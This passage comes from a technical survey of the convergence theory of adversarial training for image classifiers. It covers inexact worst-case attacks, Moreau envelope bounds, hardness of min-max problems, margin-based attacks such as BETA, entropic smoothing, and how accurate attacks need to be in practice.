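Expanding the square produces the term ĝ · (θ⁺ − θₜ), which the inequality of the first subsection bounds. Strong convexity then turns the difference between φ(θₜ) and φ(θ⁺) into the squared length of the envelope's gradient. The result is

φ_λ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ φ_λ(θₜ) − (η/2)‖∇φ_λ(θₜ)‖² + 2ηL_θθν + η²L_θθG²

Adding this up over all steps proves the theorem. Jin and colleagues credit the analysis to Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy, who studied subgradient steps on weakly convex functions in 2018. The term with ν is new.

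The one-step inequality also recovers much of what Corollary A.2 was meant to show. A step against the gradient at a worst-case input can raise φ, but it lowers the envelope whenever the squared norm of the envelope's gradient exceeds 4L_θθν + 2ηL_θθG².

Convergence is slower than for gradient descent on a smooth function. Guaranteeing an envelope gradient of length s takes on the order of s⁻⁴ updates, rather than s⁻². More updates also don't lower the floor on the squared gradient length, 4L_θθν. With L_θθ = 10 and ν = 0.01, the floor is 0.4, or a gradient length of 0.63. Guaranteeing a length of 0.1 would require ν below 0.00025.

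The earlier single-ReLU example, with loss max(θδ, 0)², shows that a floor is unavoidable. Its robust loss is θ². An attack that always returns δ = 0 has a value gap of θ² and gives a weight gradient of zero, so a weight that starts at √ν, where the gap is ν, stays there. The squared gradient of the envelope there is 16ν/9 and the theorem's floor is 8ν, so no proof could lower the floor by more than a factor of 4.5.

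Two of the theorem's conditions are easy to relax. The theorem still holds with minibatch gradients if they are correct on average and G² bounds their mean squared length. Since the proof adds up the value gaps, ν can also be an average over images and steps. An attack that falls short of the maximum loss by 1 on one image in a hundred then adds 0.01 to ν.

The condition that the attack be nearly globally optimal throughout training is much harder to meet. In the two-maxima example, the gap started tiny but grew at every step. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) shows that gradient ascent can serve as the oracle when the loss is strongly concave in δ, with a number of steps that grows only logarithmically in 1/ν. Without concavity there is no such bound on the number of steps, and the earlier 3SAT construction rules out a general polynomial-time oracle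 unless P = NP. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* points out that the usual attacks do not assess the quality of their solutions. A verifier can give an upper bound on ν, but that bound may be too loose to help.

### ReLU networks

The theorem also requires smoothness in the weights. Without it, training can fail however small the value gap is. Take one weight and one pixel, both between −1 and 1, with the loss

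f(θ, δ) = θ − 2|θ − δ|

This is a small ReLU network, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The loss is concave in δ, the only maximiser is δ = θ, and the robust loss is φ(θ) = θ, with slope 1. Suppose the attack stops at δ̂ = θ − 0.001. The value gap is only 0.002, but the weight gradient at δ̂ is −1. Starting from θ = −0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps raise the robust loss from −0.5 to 0.5 while the gap stays at 0.002, and the loss would rise by the same amount if the attack were a thousand times more accurate.

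The cause is the downward kink of −2|θ − δ| in θ, which rules out weak convexity. Replacing |z| with √(z² + w²) rounds off the kink over a width of about w but makes L_θθ equal to 2/w, so the attack has to become more accurate as w shrinks.

The worst perturbations of real networks often lie at kinks of this kind. As shown earlier, the cross-entropy is convex within each linear region, so it reaches its maximum over the region at a corner. There is therefore always a worst perturbation at which each pixel is either at its limit or determined by ReLUs whose inputs are exactly zero.

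Pauwels (2021), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, proves convergence for a class of losses that includes those of ReLU networks, but only with exact maximisers. Each round of the ridge method has three steps:

1. Find an exact global maximiser δₜ at the current weights.
2. Choose a vector u such that (u, 0) belongs to the Clarke subdifferential of f in θ and δ jointly.
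3. Move the weights to θₜ − ηₜu, with learning rates that tend to zero but have an infinite sum.

The zero in step 2 rules out incorrect slopes. In the example above, the joint subdifferential at δ = θ contains the pairs (1 − 2r, 2r) for r between −1 and 1. The second entry is zero only if r = 0, which gives the correct slope, u = 1. Differentiating in θ alone, with δ held fixed, would allow any slope from −1 to 3. So even with an exact attack, the usual training loop could step in the wrong direction at such a kink.

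The vector u need not belong to the Clarke subdifferential of φ. For the loss −δ|θ| with δ between 0 and 1, φ is zero everywhere. At θ = 0 all perturbations give the same loss, so the attack may return δ = ½. Step 2 then allows any u between −½ and ½, although the slope of φ is zero. Pauwels gives a similar example and handles such cases with conservative gradients, which assign a set of vectors to each point such that integrating any choice of them along any path gives the correct change in φ. Wrong values at θ = 0 are allowed because they contribute nothing to the integral.

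The theorem covers "definable" functions. The simplest have graphs described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. A larger class also allows exponentials and logarithms, so it includes ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. If the weights stay bounded, φ(θₜ) converges. At every limit point of the weights, some weighted average of the vectors u allowed at the exact maximisers is zero. Pauwels maximises over all δ, but one can impose a budget by evaluating the loss at the projection of δ onto the perturbation set and subtracting the distance from δ to that set.

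The theorem gives no convergence rate. Pauwels also constructs a function outside the definable class for which φ(θ) = θ between 0 and 1, but u = 0 is allowed at every weight in that range, so the method can get stuck at any of them.

*Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions* (2024) allows a persistent error e in each subgradient. If the iterates stay bounded, they eventually fluctuate around the critical points at a distance proportional to eᵖ, where the exponent p depends on the geometry of the function. This result could cover attacks that return nearly correct weight gradients, but a small value gap does not guarantee that the gradient is nearly correct. In the θ − 2|θ − δ| example, the gradient error is 2 however close the attack comes to the maximiser.

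### What a small perturbation set buys

Imperceptible attacks have small budgets, which might make the attacker's problem easier. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) replaces the loss with a Taylor approximation in δ around a fixed perturbation, such as zero, and solves the resulting problem. It again assumes smoothness.

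Their argument relies on a bound for Moreau envelopes. If two weakly convex functions never differ by more than h, the gradients of their envelopes, with λ = 1/(2L_θθ), differ by at most √(8L_θθh). Ordinary gradients have no such bound, since two functions with almost equal values can have opposite slopes. The Taylor error h shrinks with the diameter of the perturbation set, so if the set is small enough, a nearly stationary point of the simpler problem is also nearly stationary for φ.

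| Taylor order | The attacker's simplified problem | Allowed diameter for target gradient s | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the loss ignores δ | Order s | s⁻² |
| 1 | Maximise a tangent plane | Order s | s⁻² |
| 2 | Maximise a quadratic over a Euclidean ball | Order s^(2/3) | s^(−13/3), plus higher derivatives |

Under an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM solves the first-order problem exactly. But the allowed diameter of the perturbation set is of the same order even without an attack. When the set is that small, a stationary point of the ordinary loss is already nearly stationary for φ, so the first-order theorem mostly covers cases in which the attack makes little difference.

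Budgets used in practice are much larger by this measure. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean diameter of about 3.5. With smoothness constants of 10, the first-order theorem could guarantee only a gradient length in the tens, even before its numerical factors are included. The theorem also does not explain why one-step training was enough on ImageNet at 2/255, since that budget has a diameter of about 6 for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

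Ostrovskii and colleagues show that their limits on the diameter are nearly the best possible for this approach. If the order grew like the logarithm of 1/s, the diameter would not have to shrink with s, but the simplified problem is itself intractable at order 3 and above.

### The hardness of local min-max points

Much of the theory of min-max problems concerns a different target, a pair (θ, δ) at which neither player can gain much by a small move. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), study pairs at which no move within a given distance improves either player's result by more than a given tolerance. If the distance is small enough relative to the tolerance, such pairs always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, such as computing a Nash equilibrium. No one knows a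 polynomial-time algorithm for the whole class.

Their proof needed constraints that couple the two players, meaning that the choice of θ restricts the choice of δ. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that such constraints can make the problem hard even for a bilinear function, which is linear in each player's variables. In adversarial training, however, the weights do not restrict which perturbations are allowed.

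Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) settled the uncoupled case in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even when every variable of both players can independently take any value between 0 and 1. Unless PPAD = P, therefore, no algorithm can find such pairs in time polynomial in the problem size and the inverse of the tolerance. They contrast this with gradient descent on a single function, where the function's value measures progress. Alternating descent and ascent has no such measure in general, which is consistent with its tendency to cycle.

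Finding a stationary point of φ is a different problem, and the hardness result does not apply to it when a max-oracle is available. The Moreau envelope then measures progress, and the number of oracle calls is polynomial, but implementing the oracle is difficult.

Ostrovskii and colleagues give another example of a pair that is useless for robustness. The loss is f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2. The only pair at which neither player can gain to first order is (0, 0), where the loss is 0. But the robust loss φ at θ = 0 is 8/3, because the attacker can choose δ = −2. The minimum of φ is 2/3, at θ = 1, where δ = −2 and δ = 1 are equally strong attacks.

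Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point as a better-suited solution concept, in which the attacker responds to each change in the weights but only within a small neighbourhood. They prove that the global minimiser of φ, paired with its worst perturbation, need not be a local minimax point or even have zero gradients. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) presents a method that combines gradient steps with comparisons of function values. The method converges to any local minimax point that meets certain regularity conditions if it starts nearby. However, the attacker can still be at a false maximum at a local minimax point. In the two-maxima example with θ capped at 1, the pair (1, −1) is a local minimax point with loss −0.01, although the robust loss there is 3.

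Boţ and Böhm judge convergence by φ alone, arguing that only the classifier matters in adversarial learning. This is the right choice for adversarial training because no one uses the final perturbations.

### Refitting the model after every attack

Adversarial training may not converge if each weight update is too large, even when the classifier is linear and the attacks are exact. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a procedure in which the attacker finds the worst perturbation of every example and the trainer then fully refits the classifier to the perturbed data.

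The trouble comes from features that average μ for one class and −μ for the other, where μ is smaller than the budget ε. If such a feature has a positive weight, the attack moves each class's average past zero, and the refitted weight is negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the attack moves the averages the other way, and the next weight is positive or zero.

For example, take μ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and the loss 1 − w(μ − ε · sign(w)) + w²/2, which is the average hinge loss of a single weight w near zero plus a penalty on its size. A complete refit after each attack sets w to the average of the perturbed feature, so w alternates between 0.03 and −0.01 forever. The robust loss, 1 − 0.01w + 0.02|w| + w²/2, is smallest at w = 0. If the trainer instead takes one gradient step after each attack, with a learning rate of 0.1, w moves towards zero and then stays within 0.003 of it.

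Balcan and colleagues prove that complete refitting fails to converge when there are enough such features and the penalty on the weights is large enough. In a synthetic test with about 2,000 of them and one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time, the alternating procedure reached 100% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the robust loss directly, with the formula for the worst perturbation inside the objective, gave 70% for both ordinary and robust accuracy.

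This does not settle what happens with small gradient steps. For a linear classifier, the robust loss is convex and a gradient step at the exact worst perturbation is a subgradient step on that loss, so the standard convergence argument applies. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar contrast for linearly separable data. Complete refitting may take exponentially many rounds to find a classifier that separates the classes by a large margin, while gradient steps need only polynomially many.

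Balcan and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. With one gradient step per attack, the alternating procedure produced a classifier about as robust as the one from direct minimisation. They call this surprising, although Danskin's theorem predicts it. The two methods compute the same gradient wherever no weight is zero. Taking two steps on the same perturbations lowered robust accuracy by about 10 points, and taking three lowered it by almost 20. Deep network training usually computes a new attack for every weight update, which is closer to the one-step case, but a high learning rate can have a similar effect to several small steps against an outdated perturbation.

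## Can the attack's problem be changed so that training provably converges?

Several changes to the attack's problem make training provably converge, but usually to a stationary point of some function other than the robust loss φ. One is the distance penalty described earlier. Others make the attack a smooth function of the weights, give it a different loss to maximise, or replace the maximum with an average over random perturbations. Of these, only the random average leads to a proof of convergence for φ itself without an exact attack, and it needs far too many samples to work on images.

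### The term that training leaves out

Treat the attack as an algorithm A that starts from a fixed point and returns the perturbation A(θ) for the weights θ. The attack's loss is then f(θ, A(θ)), and its derivative in θ is

∇_θ f(θ, A(θ)) + DA(θ) ∇_δ f(θ, A(θ))

where DA(θ) contains the rate at which each pixel's perturbation changes with each weight. Standard training uses only the first term. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, write the derivative in this form for an attacker who may have a different objective from the trainer.

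By Danskin's theorem, the second term vanishes if the attack returns the exact maximiser of the training loss and that maximiser moves smoothly with the weights. The second term can matter if the attack is inexact, because the loss may still have a nonzero slope with respect to pixels that change with the weights.

Sign-based PGD from a fixed start returns the same perturbation until a sign flips, so its second term is zero almost everywhere. Each step adds α, 0 or −α to each pixel before clipping, so K steps on d pixels can end at no more than 3ᵈᴷ points. The attack's loss can jump when the perturbation switches from one of these points to another.

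In the two-maxima example, the loss is 1 + 2θ at δ = 1 and 0.99 − θ at δ = −1. If the attack always starts at δ = −0.1, it ends at δ = −1 when θ is below about 0.132 and at δ = 1 when θ is just above, so the attack's loss jumps there from 0.86 to 1.26. Training from θ = 0 increases θ until it reaches the jump, then keeps moving it back and forth across the jump. The robust loss φ is 1.26 there, while its minimum is 0.993. The attack's loss has gradient −1 just below the jump and 2 just above it. The proofs for smooth or weakly convex functions do not cover this loss because it jumps.

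Averaging over uniform random starts removes the jumps, so the attack's average loss varies smoothly with θ. Part of that variation is the missing term, which comes from changes in the share of starts that lead to each maximum. No single gradient includes this term, so the average of the gradients is not the gradient of the average loss. In this example, training with one random start settled near θ = −0.62, where the gradients average to zero. The average loss still has a slope of −0.22 there, so training fails to reach a stationary point even of its own average loss. The nearby minimum of the average loss is at about θ = −0.26, where the robust loss is 1.25, compared with 1.61 where training settled.

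Zhang and colleagues argue that the sign operation makes guarantees for one-step training hard to obtain. Their alternative, Fast-BAT, gives the attacker a smooth problem without the sign, for which the second term of the gradient has a formula. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it reached 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.87% for ordinary one-step training. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 82.39% to 79.97%, and an epoch took 61.4 seconds instead of 23.1. Fast-BAT changes both the attack and the gradient, so these results do not show how much the second term contributed.

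### Differentiating through a smooth attack

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, keep both terms. They assume that the attacker has k algorithms A₁, …, A_k, each with its own random seed, and uses whichever answer gives the highest loss. Each algorithm must be smooth, meaning that its answer and the derivative of its answer change at limited rates as the weights change. Training then minimises

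g(θ) = E[max over i of f(θ, Aᵢ(θ))]

where the expectation is over the seeds. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw new seeds and run all k attacks on the current weights.
2. Keep the answer with the highest loss.
3. Differentiate through every step of that attack to obtain both terms of the derivative.
4. Move the weights against this derivative.

If f is also smooth, each f(θ, Aᵢ(θ)) is smooth and g is weakly convex, so the Moreau envelope argument from the previous section applies. On the order of s⁻⁴ updates are enough to guarantee an envelope gradient of expected length s. For deterministic attacks, a second algorithm needs about s⁻³ gradient evaluations, or about s⁻² times a factor polynomial in k.

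This theorem has no floor that depends on the value gap, unlike the theorem of Jin and colleagues for approximate maximisers. Because g is defined by what the attack finds, the gap causes no error in the gradient. Instead, g lies below φ by the average value gap, which this theorem does not bound.

The constants can also be very large. With K steps of gradient ascent, the attack's output can change with the weights at a rate as high as (1 + αL)ᴷ, where L is the smoothness constant of f. This growth can occur when the loss curves upward in δ. For example, if f(θ, δ) = θδ + ½δ², ascent from δ = 0 with α = 1 gives δ = θ, then 3θ, then 7θ, and 1,023θ after ten steps. The number of updates in the theorem grows roughly like (1 + αL)⁴ᴷ, so at αL = 1 each additional attack step multiplies the number of updates by 16. The constants grow only polynomially with K if f is concave in δ, and do not grow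 with K if f is strongly concave in δ.

Better constants would not remove a further difficulty. As the weight changes, the true worst perturbation can jump from one maximum to another, but the output of a continuous attack has to pass through everything in between. In the two-maxima example, suppose PGD starts at δ = −0.1 and moves in proportion to the gradient instead of its sign. At θ ≈ 0.132, this start is exactly at the minimum between the two maxima, where the slope is zero, so the attack never moves. It returns a loss of 0.03, while φ is 1.26. The attack's loss therefore has a dip at this weight, and training with the full derivative can converge to the bottom of it. More attack steps make the dip narrower, and random starts or several attacks make it shallower on average.

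Fiez and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with ten steps of gradient ascent and five runs per setting. Models trained with the full derivative were more robust to attacks of various step sizes and lengths than models trained with the usual partial derivative. The gradients did not grow exponentially with the number of attack steps. They estimate that computing the full derivative takes at most twice as much computation as evaluating the attack's loss.

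However, projection is not smooth in the required sense, so the experiments used gradient ascent without it. Only the number and size of the steps limited the perturbations, so the results do not measure φ for any fixed ε. A toy generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a discriminator with one weight each compete, also suggests that the missing term has a limited role. Alternating descent and ascent cycled instead of converging. When the discriminator was restarted before each generator update, as adversarial training normally does with its attack, training converged with either gradient, and the full derivative only made it faster.

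One can also train a second network to produce the perturbations. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, prove under smoothness conditions that a neural network can approximate the best attack arbitrarily closely. Their convergence rates are for a growing number of training examples and don't bound how many weight updates training needs.

### Reflecting the attacker's loss

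*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) changes the loss that the attack maximises. There are two classes, with labels y = ±1, and the network predicts the sign of its output F(x). Let z = yF(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Training minimises the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), but the attack maximises its reflection, −log(1 + eᶻ).

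Both functions fall as z rises, so they have the same worst perturbation, and the trainer's target is still φ. The reflection changes the length of the attack's gradient. If q is the probability of the wrong label, the usual gradient contains the factor q and the reflected one contains the factor 1 − q. For an image that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.9999, the factor rises from 0.0001 to 0.9999. This removes the saturation that made FOSC misleading on overconfident networks. Sign-based attacks don't use the gradient's length, so they gain almost nothing.

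The proof concerns ℓ2 attacks on a network with one hidden layer of m leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant c instead of setting them to zero. Training changes the hidden weights W and leaves the output weights fixed at κ or −κ. Let q* be the probability of the wrong label under a sufficiently strong perturbation, and q̂ the probability under the best perturbation found in K steps of PGD. With a small enough step size α,

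q* ≤ 2q̂ + 4ε²/(αK)

So PGD on the reflected loss eventually reaches at least about half of q*. This may not be enough to cause an error. If q* is 0.6, the bound guarantees only a q̂ of about 0.3.

An attack can be "sufficiently strong" on an image that the network classifies correctly only if c is at least ½. Once W is rescaled to length 1, the perturbation must push z down to −β, where β = 2ε(1 − c)κ√m, but moving the input by ε changes z by at most εκ√m. (The proof also treats two perturbed inputs as at most ε apart, when they can be 2ε apart. Correcting this raises the threshold to ¾.) Leaky ReLUs typically have a c of around 0.01, so for them the theorem covers only images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Mianjy and Arora point out that a smaller κ can make β arbitrarily small, but it also shrinks z by the same factor. The theorem avoids this restriction in the linear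 case, c = 1, where β is zero and the attack only has to push z down to zero.

The convergence proof for training as a whole assumes that a linear classifier separates the classes with a margin γ larger than ε. Each update increases the hidden weights' component in a fixed direction, built from the linear classifier, by an amount proportional to q̂(γ − ε). Each update also increases the squared length of the weights by at most 3η, so after T updates their length is at most of order √T. The component in one direction cannot exceed the total length, so the average q̂ must shrink like 1/√T.

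This part of the proof works for any attack that stays within the budget, however weak, but it bounds only the errors under that attack. Combining it with the inequality for PGD gives a bound for all sufficiently strong perturbations. This bound holds on new data from the same distribution, which a stationary point of φ does not guarantee. In the linear case with inputs of length at most 1, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, about 155 million updates guarantee an expected robust error of at most 2%. For a target error of order s, the total computation, including the attack steps, grows like s⁻³ if the weights stay bounded and like s⁻⁵ in the worst case.

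The experimental results are consistent with the explanation based on gradient length. On handwritten 0s and 1s, an ordinarily trained network had an error of 0.3% when an ℓ2 PGD attack used the usual loss and 25.6% when it used the reflected loss. For FGSM, the two losses gave the same error. Training on reflected ℓ2 attacks instead of ordinary ones lowered the error under the reflected attack from 3.4% to 0.8%.

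On CIFAR-10, Mianjy and Arora used an attack that raises the probability of the most likely wrong class. This changed robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points across 16 combinations of budget and attack length. They also show why the most likely wrong class can be a bad target. For example, a linear classifier might give three classes the scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, with an image at (1, 0) and a budget of 0.3. The second class has the highest wrong score but cannot overtake the first within the budget. The third class starts with a score of 0 but reaches 3 at (1, 0.3), where the first class scores 2.

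### Separate objectives for attacker and trainer

With more than two classes, cross-entropy and classification error can favour different perturbations. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues therefore propose a non-zero-sum formulation, in which the attacker and the trainer optimise different functions. With ten classes, an image is always classified correctly if its loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and always misclassified if its loss is above ln 10 ≈ 2.30, but between these values it can be classified either way. If the correct class has probability 0.11 and no other class has more than 0.10, the prediction is right even though the loss is 2.21. If the correct class has probability 0.49 and another class has 0.51, the prediction is wrong even though the loss is only 0.71.

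An attack that exactly maximizes cross-entropy can still miss an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues give a linear example with three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The image is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.8. Cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0.97 at the perturbation (0, 0.8), but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. At a perturbation of about (0.57, 0.57), cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the prediction is wrong because the third class scores 0.57 and the first scores 0.43.

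The BETA attack instead maximises a margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It runs a separate attack for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If the maximisation is exact, a positive largest margin gives an adversarial example, and a negative one proves that none exists. The trainer then lowers the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

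This objective stays fairly close to φ. If M is the largest margin that any allowed perturbation achieves, the cross-entropy at BETA's exact answer is at least log(1 + eᴹ), while φ for ten classes is at most log(1 + 9eᴹ). The two therefore differ by at most ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and by much less when M is very negative. Divided by ln 2, both are upper bounds on the robust error, and BETA's is at least as tight. Robey and colleagues' claim that the usual relaxation voids all guarantees on robustness is therefore too strong for training, but it is a fair criticism of the attack, since a perturbation that maximises cross-entropy may leave the prediction unchanged.

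They guarantee that the margin problem is equivalent to maximising the classification error, but they do not prove that training converges. Separating the objectives removes part of the usual justification, because Danskin's theorem requires the attacker to maximise the function that the trainer minimises. In the linear example, the cross-entropy still rises as the perturbation moves from (0.57, 0.57) towards (0, 0.8), so the omitted term can be nonzero even at an exact solution of the margin problem. The training objective can also jump when two perturbations tie on margin but have different cross-entropies. A smoothed variant weights the losses for all wrong classes by their margins, so that tied classes contribute equally, much as Danskin's Descent Direction combines several gradients.

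The CIFAR-10 comparison used a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best checkpoint and then the last:

| Training (attack steps) | Unperturbed | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (10) | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| BETA (5) | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA (10) | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
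| BETA (20) | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

No single column is reliable, because APGD, usually the stronger attack, left the last PGD-trained checkpoint with higher accuracy than plain PGD did. Under the most damaging attack for each network, ten-step BETA training beats ten-step PGD training by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint and by 4.7 points at the last. BETA's advantage therefore comes mostly from robustness hardly declining late in training, and stopping PGD training early gives nearly the same result. BETA also runs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, so training requires much more computation.

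Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy that Rice and colleagues found late in training, comes from using the wrong attack objective. Training on two classes would be a good test, because margin and cross-entropy then have the same worst perturbation. If the explanation is right, PGD training should not show the decline in that case.

BETA is also useful for evaluation. With 30 iterations, its accuracy estimates for nine leading models were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. A version of APGD that, like BETA, targets individual classes matched AutoAttack at least as closely in the same number of iterations, so the objective probably matters more here than the optimiser.

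### Averaging over random perturbations

Entropic smoothing replaces the search for a maximum with an average. For one image and a temperature r, the smoothed robust loss is

φᵣ(θ) = r log(average over δ of exp(f(θ, δ)/r))

where δ is uniformly distributed over the perturbation set. A high temperature gives roughly the average loss under random noise. As r falls to zero, the largest losses dominate and φᵣ rises to φ. Piat, Fadili and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, estimate the average from N random perturbations. The gradient is then a weighted average of the gradients at these perturbations, with weights proportional to exp(f(θ, δ)/r), and training needs no attack at all.

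In the two-maxima example at θ = 0, an attack that stopped at the wrong maximum gave a gradient of −1 instead of 2. With r = 0.01 and enough samples, the higher maximum gets 73% of the weight and the gradient is about 1.2, which has the right sign. The smoothed loss has its minimum near θ = −0.006, where φ is within 0.003 of its own minimum. But only one random perturbation in 200 falls within 0.01 of the higher maximum. If eight pixels each had to be that close to their worst values, only about one sample in 2.6 × 10¹⁸ would qualify.

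The error bounds have the same problem. For m input dimensions, the smoothing error is at most mr log(1/r) plus a term that depends on how fast the loss varies with the input. With N samples, the expected sampling error is at most r exp(Δ/r)/√N, where Δ is the range of the loss. If Δ = 2 and r = 0.1, reducing the sampling bound to 0.1 takes e⁴⁰ samples, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image, mr log(1/r) is below 0.1 only when r is below about 0.0000025.

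In return, Piat and colleagues obtain a guarantee for φ itself. They lower r during training, increase N fast enough that the sampling error keeps shrinking, and project the weights back into a bounded convex set. If the loss is smooth in the weights and belongs to the definable class that Pauwels used, every limit point of training is a stationary point of φ over that set. The proof doesn't require concavity or an exact attack, but it gives no convergence rate. Because the number of samples is exponential, the result doesn't contradict the hardness results for exact attacks.

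With r and N fixed, training instead approaches stationary points of the sampled, smoothed loss. These are close to stationary for φ only if the sampling and smoothing errors are both small. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) improves the sampling method for a fixed amount of smoothing and reaches a nearly stationary point of the smoothed loss with about s⁻⁴ samples. It also allows other kinds of smoothing, such as averaging the loss over the worst 1% of perturbations.

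Their analysis of small budgets shows that if the temperature shrinks faster than the budget, the smoothed loss approaches the first-order approximation of φ, which is the ordinary loss plus ε times a norm of the input gradient. If the budget shrinks faster, the term added to the ordinary loss instead measures how much the loss varies under random perturbations, and training protects mainly against noise.

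Piat and colleagues tested their method on a dataset with only eight features, which describe the page layout of a medieval Bible and identify its copyists. They used 500,000 random perturbations and a temperature of 0.0001. The trained model was about as robust as one trained with PGD, though the PGD-trained model did slightly better under PGD attacks. Training took 11 hours, compared with 47 minutes for PGD on the same type of processor.

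These settings are far outside the range where the error bounds are informative. If the loss varies by 1, the factor exp(Δ/r) is e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. At such a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the single worst sample, so the method is effectively a random search. In eight dimensions, 500,000 samples are about as dense as a grid with five points per feature, but on an image they would cover almost none of the search space.

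A more selective sampler could reduce the computation needed. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2020) draws perturbations with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient ascent and favors perturbations with a high loss. But a short run can stay near the first local maximum it reaches, much like PGD. Piat and colleagues' error bounds also wouldn't apply directly, because they assume independent uniform samples.

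## How accurate do attacks need to be in practice?

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a one-step attack is accurate enough for much of training, because the loss is nearly linear over the perturbation set. But training on one-step attacks can make the loss so nonlinear that the attack misses the maximum on almost every image, with no visible sign in the training loss. Training on attacks of seven or ten steps avoids this failure but takes about four times the computation, and the best one-step methods now come within about half a percentage point of it.

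### Attack steps or weight updates?

With m attack steps, each weight update takes m + 1 forward and backward passes through the network, so seven-step PGD needs eight passes and FGSM needs two. With a fixed number of passes, training can use a few accurate gradients or many rough ones.

The convergence bounds for strongly concave losses suggest how to divide passes between attack steps and weight updates. The sampling-noise term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of updates, while the attack's error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the bound is 64/√T + 100 × 0.5ᵐ for T updates with m attack steps each. With a million passes, the best choice is 13 attack steps and about 71,000 updates. With a hundred million, it is 16 steps and 5.9 million updates. Once the attack is reasonably accurate, nearly all additional computation should go to more weight updates.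 However, the calculation relies on strong concavity, which ReLU networks lack, and it concerns only the training loss.

*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) analyses a way to reduce the computation each attack step needs. It treats the layers of a network as successive moments in time, the weights as controls and the perturbation as a disturbance to the starting state. The perturbation enters only through the first layer, so the chain rule splits the attack's gradient into two factors, the derivative of the first layer, which is quick to compute, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, which requires a pass through the whole network. The algorithm, YOPO ("you only propagate once"), computes the second factor m times per weight update and reuses each result for n attack steps.

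Reusing an old gradient makes it inaccurate, so the attack has what optimisation theorists call an inexact gradient oracle. In the convergence theorem, the attack contributes an error of the form

Aρᵐⁿ⁺¹ + B(n − 1)²

where ρ is below 1 and A and B are constants. The first term comes from stopping the attack early and the second from the frozen gradient. With A = 1, ρ = 0.9, B = 0.01 and m = 5, the error falls from 0.53 at n = 1 to 0.20 at n = 4, then rises to 0.81 at n = 10. Increasing m always lowers the bound.

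Experiments on MNIST matched this pattern. With m fixed at 5 or 10, robust accuracy after ten epochs dropped quickly once n passed a certain point. This shows that too many steps along a stale gradient reduce robust accuracy, but it is not evidence against additional PGD steps with fresh gradients. If the first layer is linear, n steps along a stale gradient under an ℓ∞ budget are equivalent to a single step n times as long, so a large n brings back the weakness of FGSM.

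The theorem assumes strong concavity and excludes ReLUs. Its proof also bounds the length of the input gradient by the value gap, but this bound fails when the worst perturbation is on the boundary of the allowed set. Bounding the distance to the maximiser directly would avoid that problem.

### A falling loss is weak evidence

When Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, the loss on those examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropping sharply on CIFAR-10 whenever they cut the learning rate. They concluded that training was solving the original min-max problem. The curves show only a lower bound on φ, but later tests support much of the conclusion. AutoAttack reduced the reported accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network by only three percentage points.

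Madry et al. trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM that resisted FGSM but not PGD, so success against the training attack can be misleading. They argued that FGSM produces a narrow set of examples to which the network can overfit, but that it works for small ε because the loss is then close to linear.

A small example shows how training can defeat the attack without making the model robust. Take one pixel, with δ between −1 and 1, and the loss

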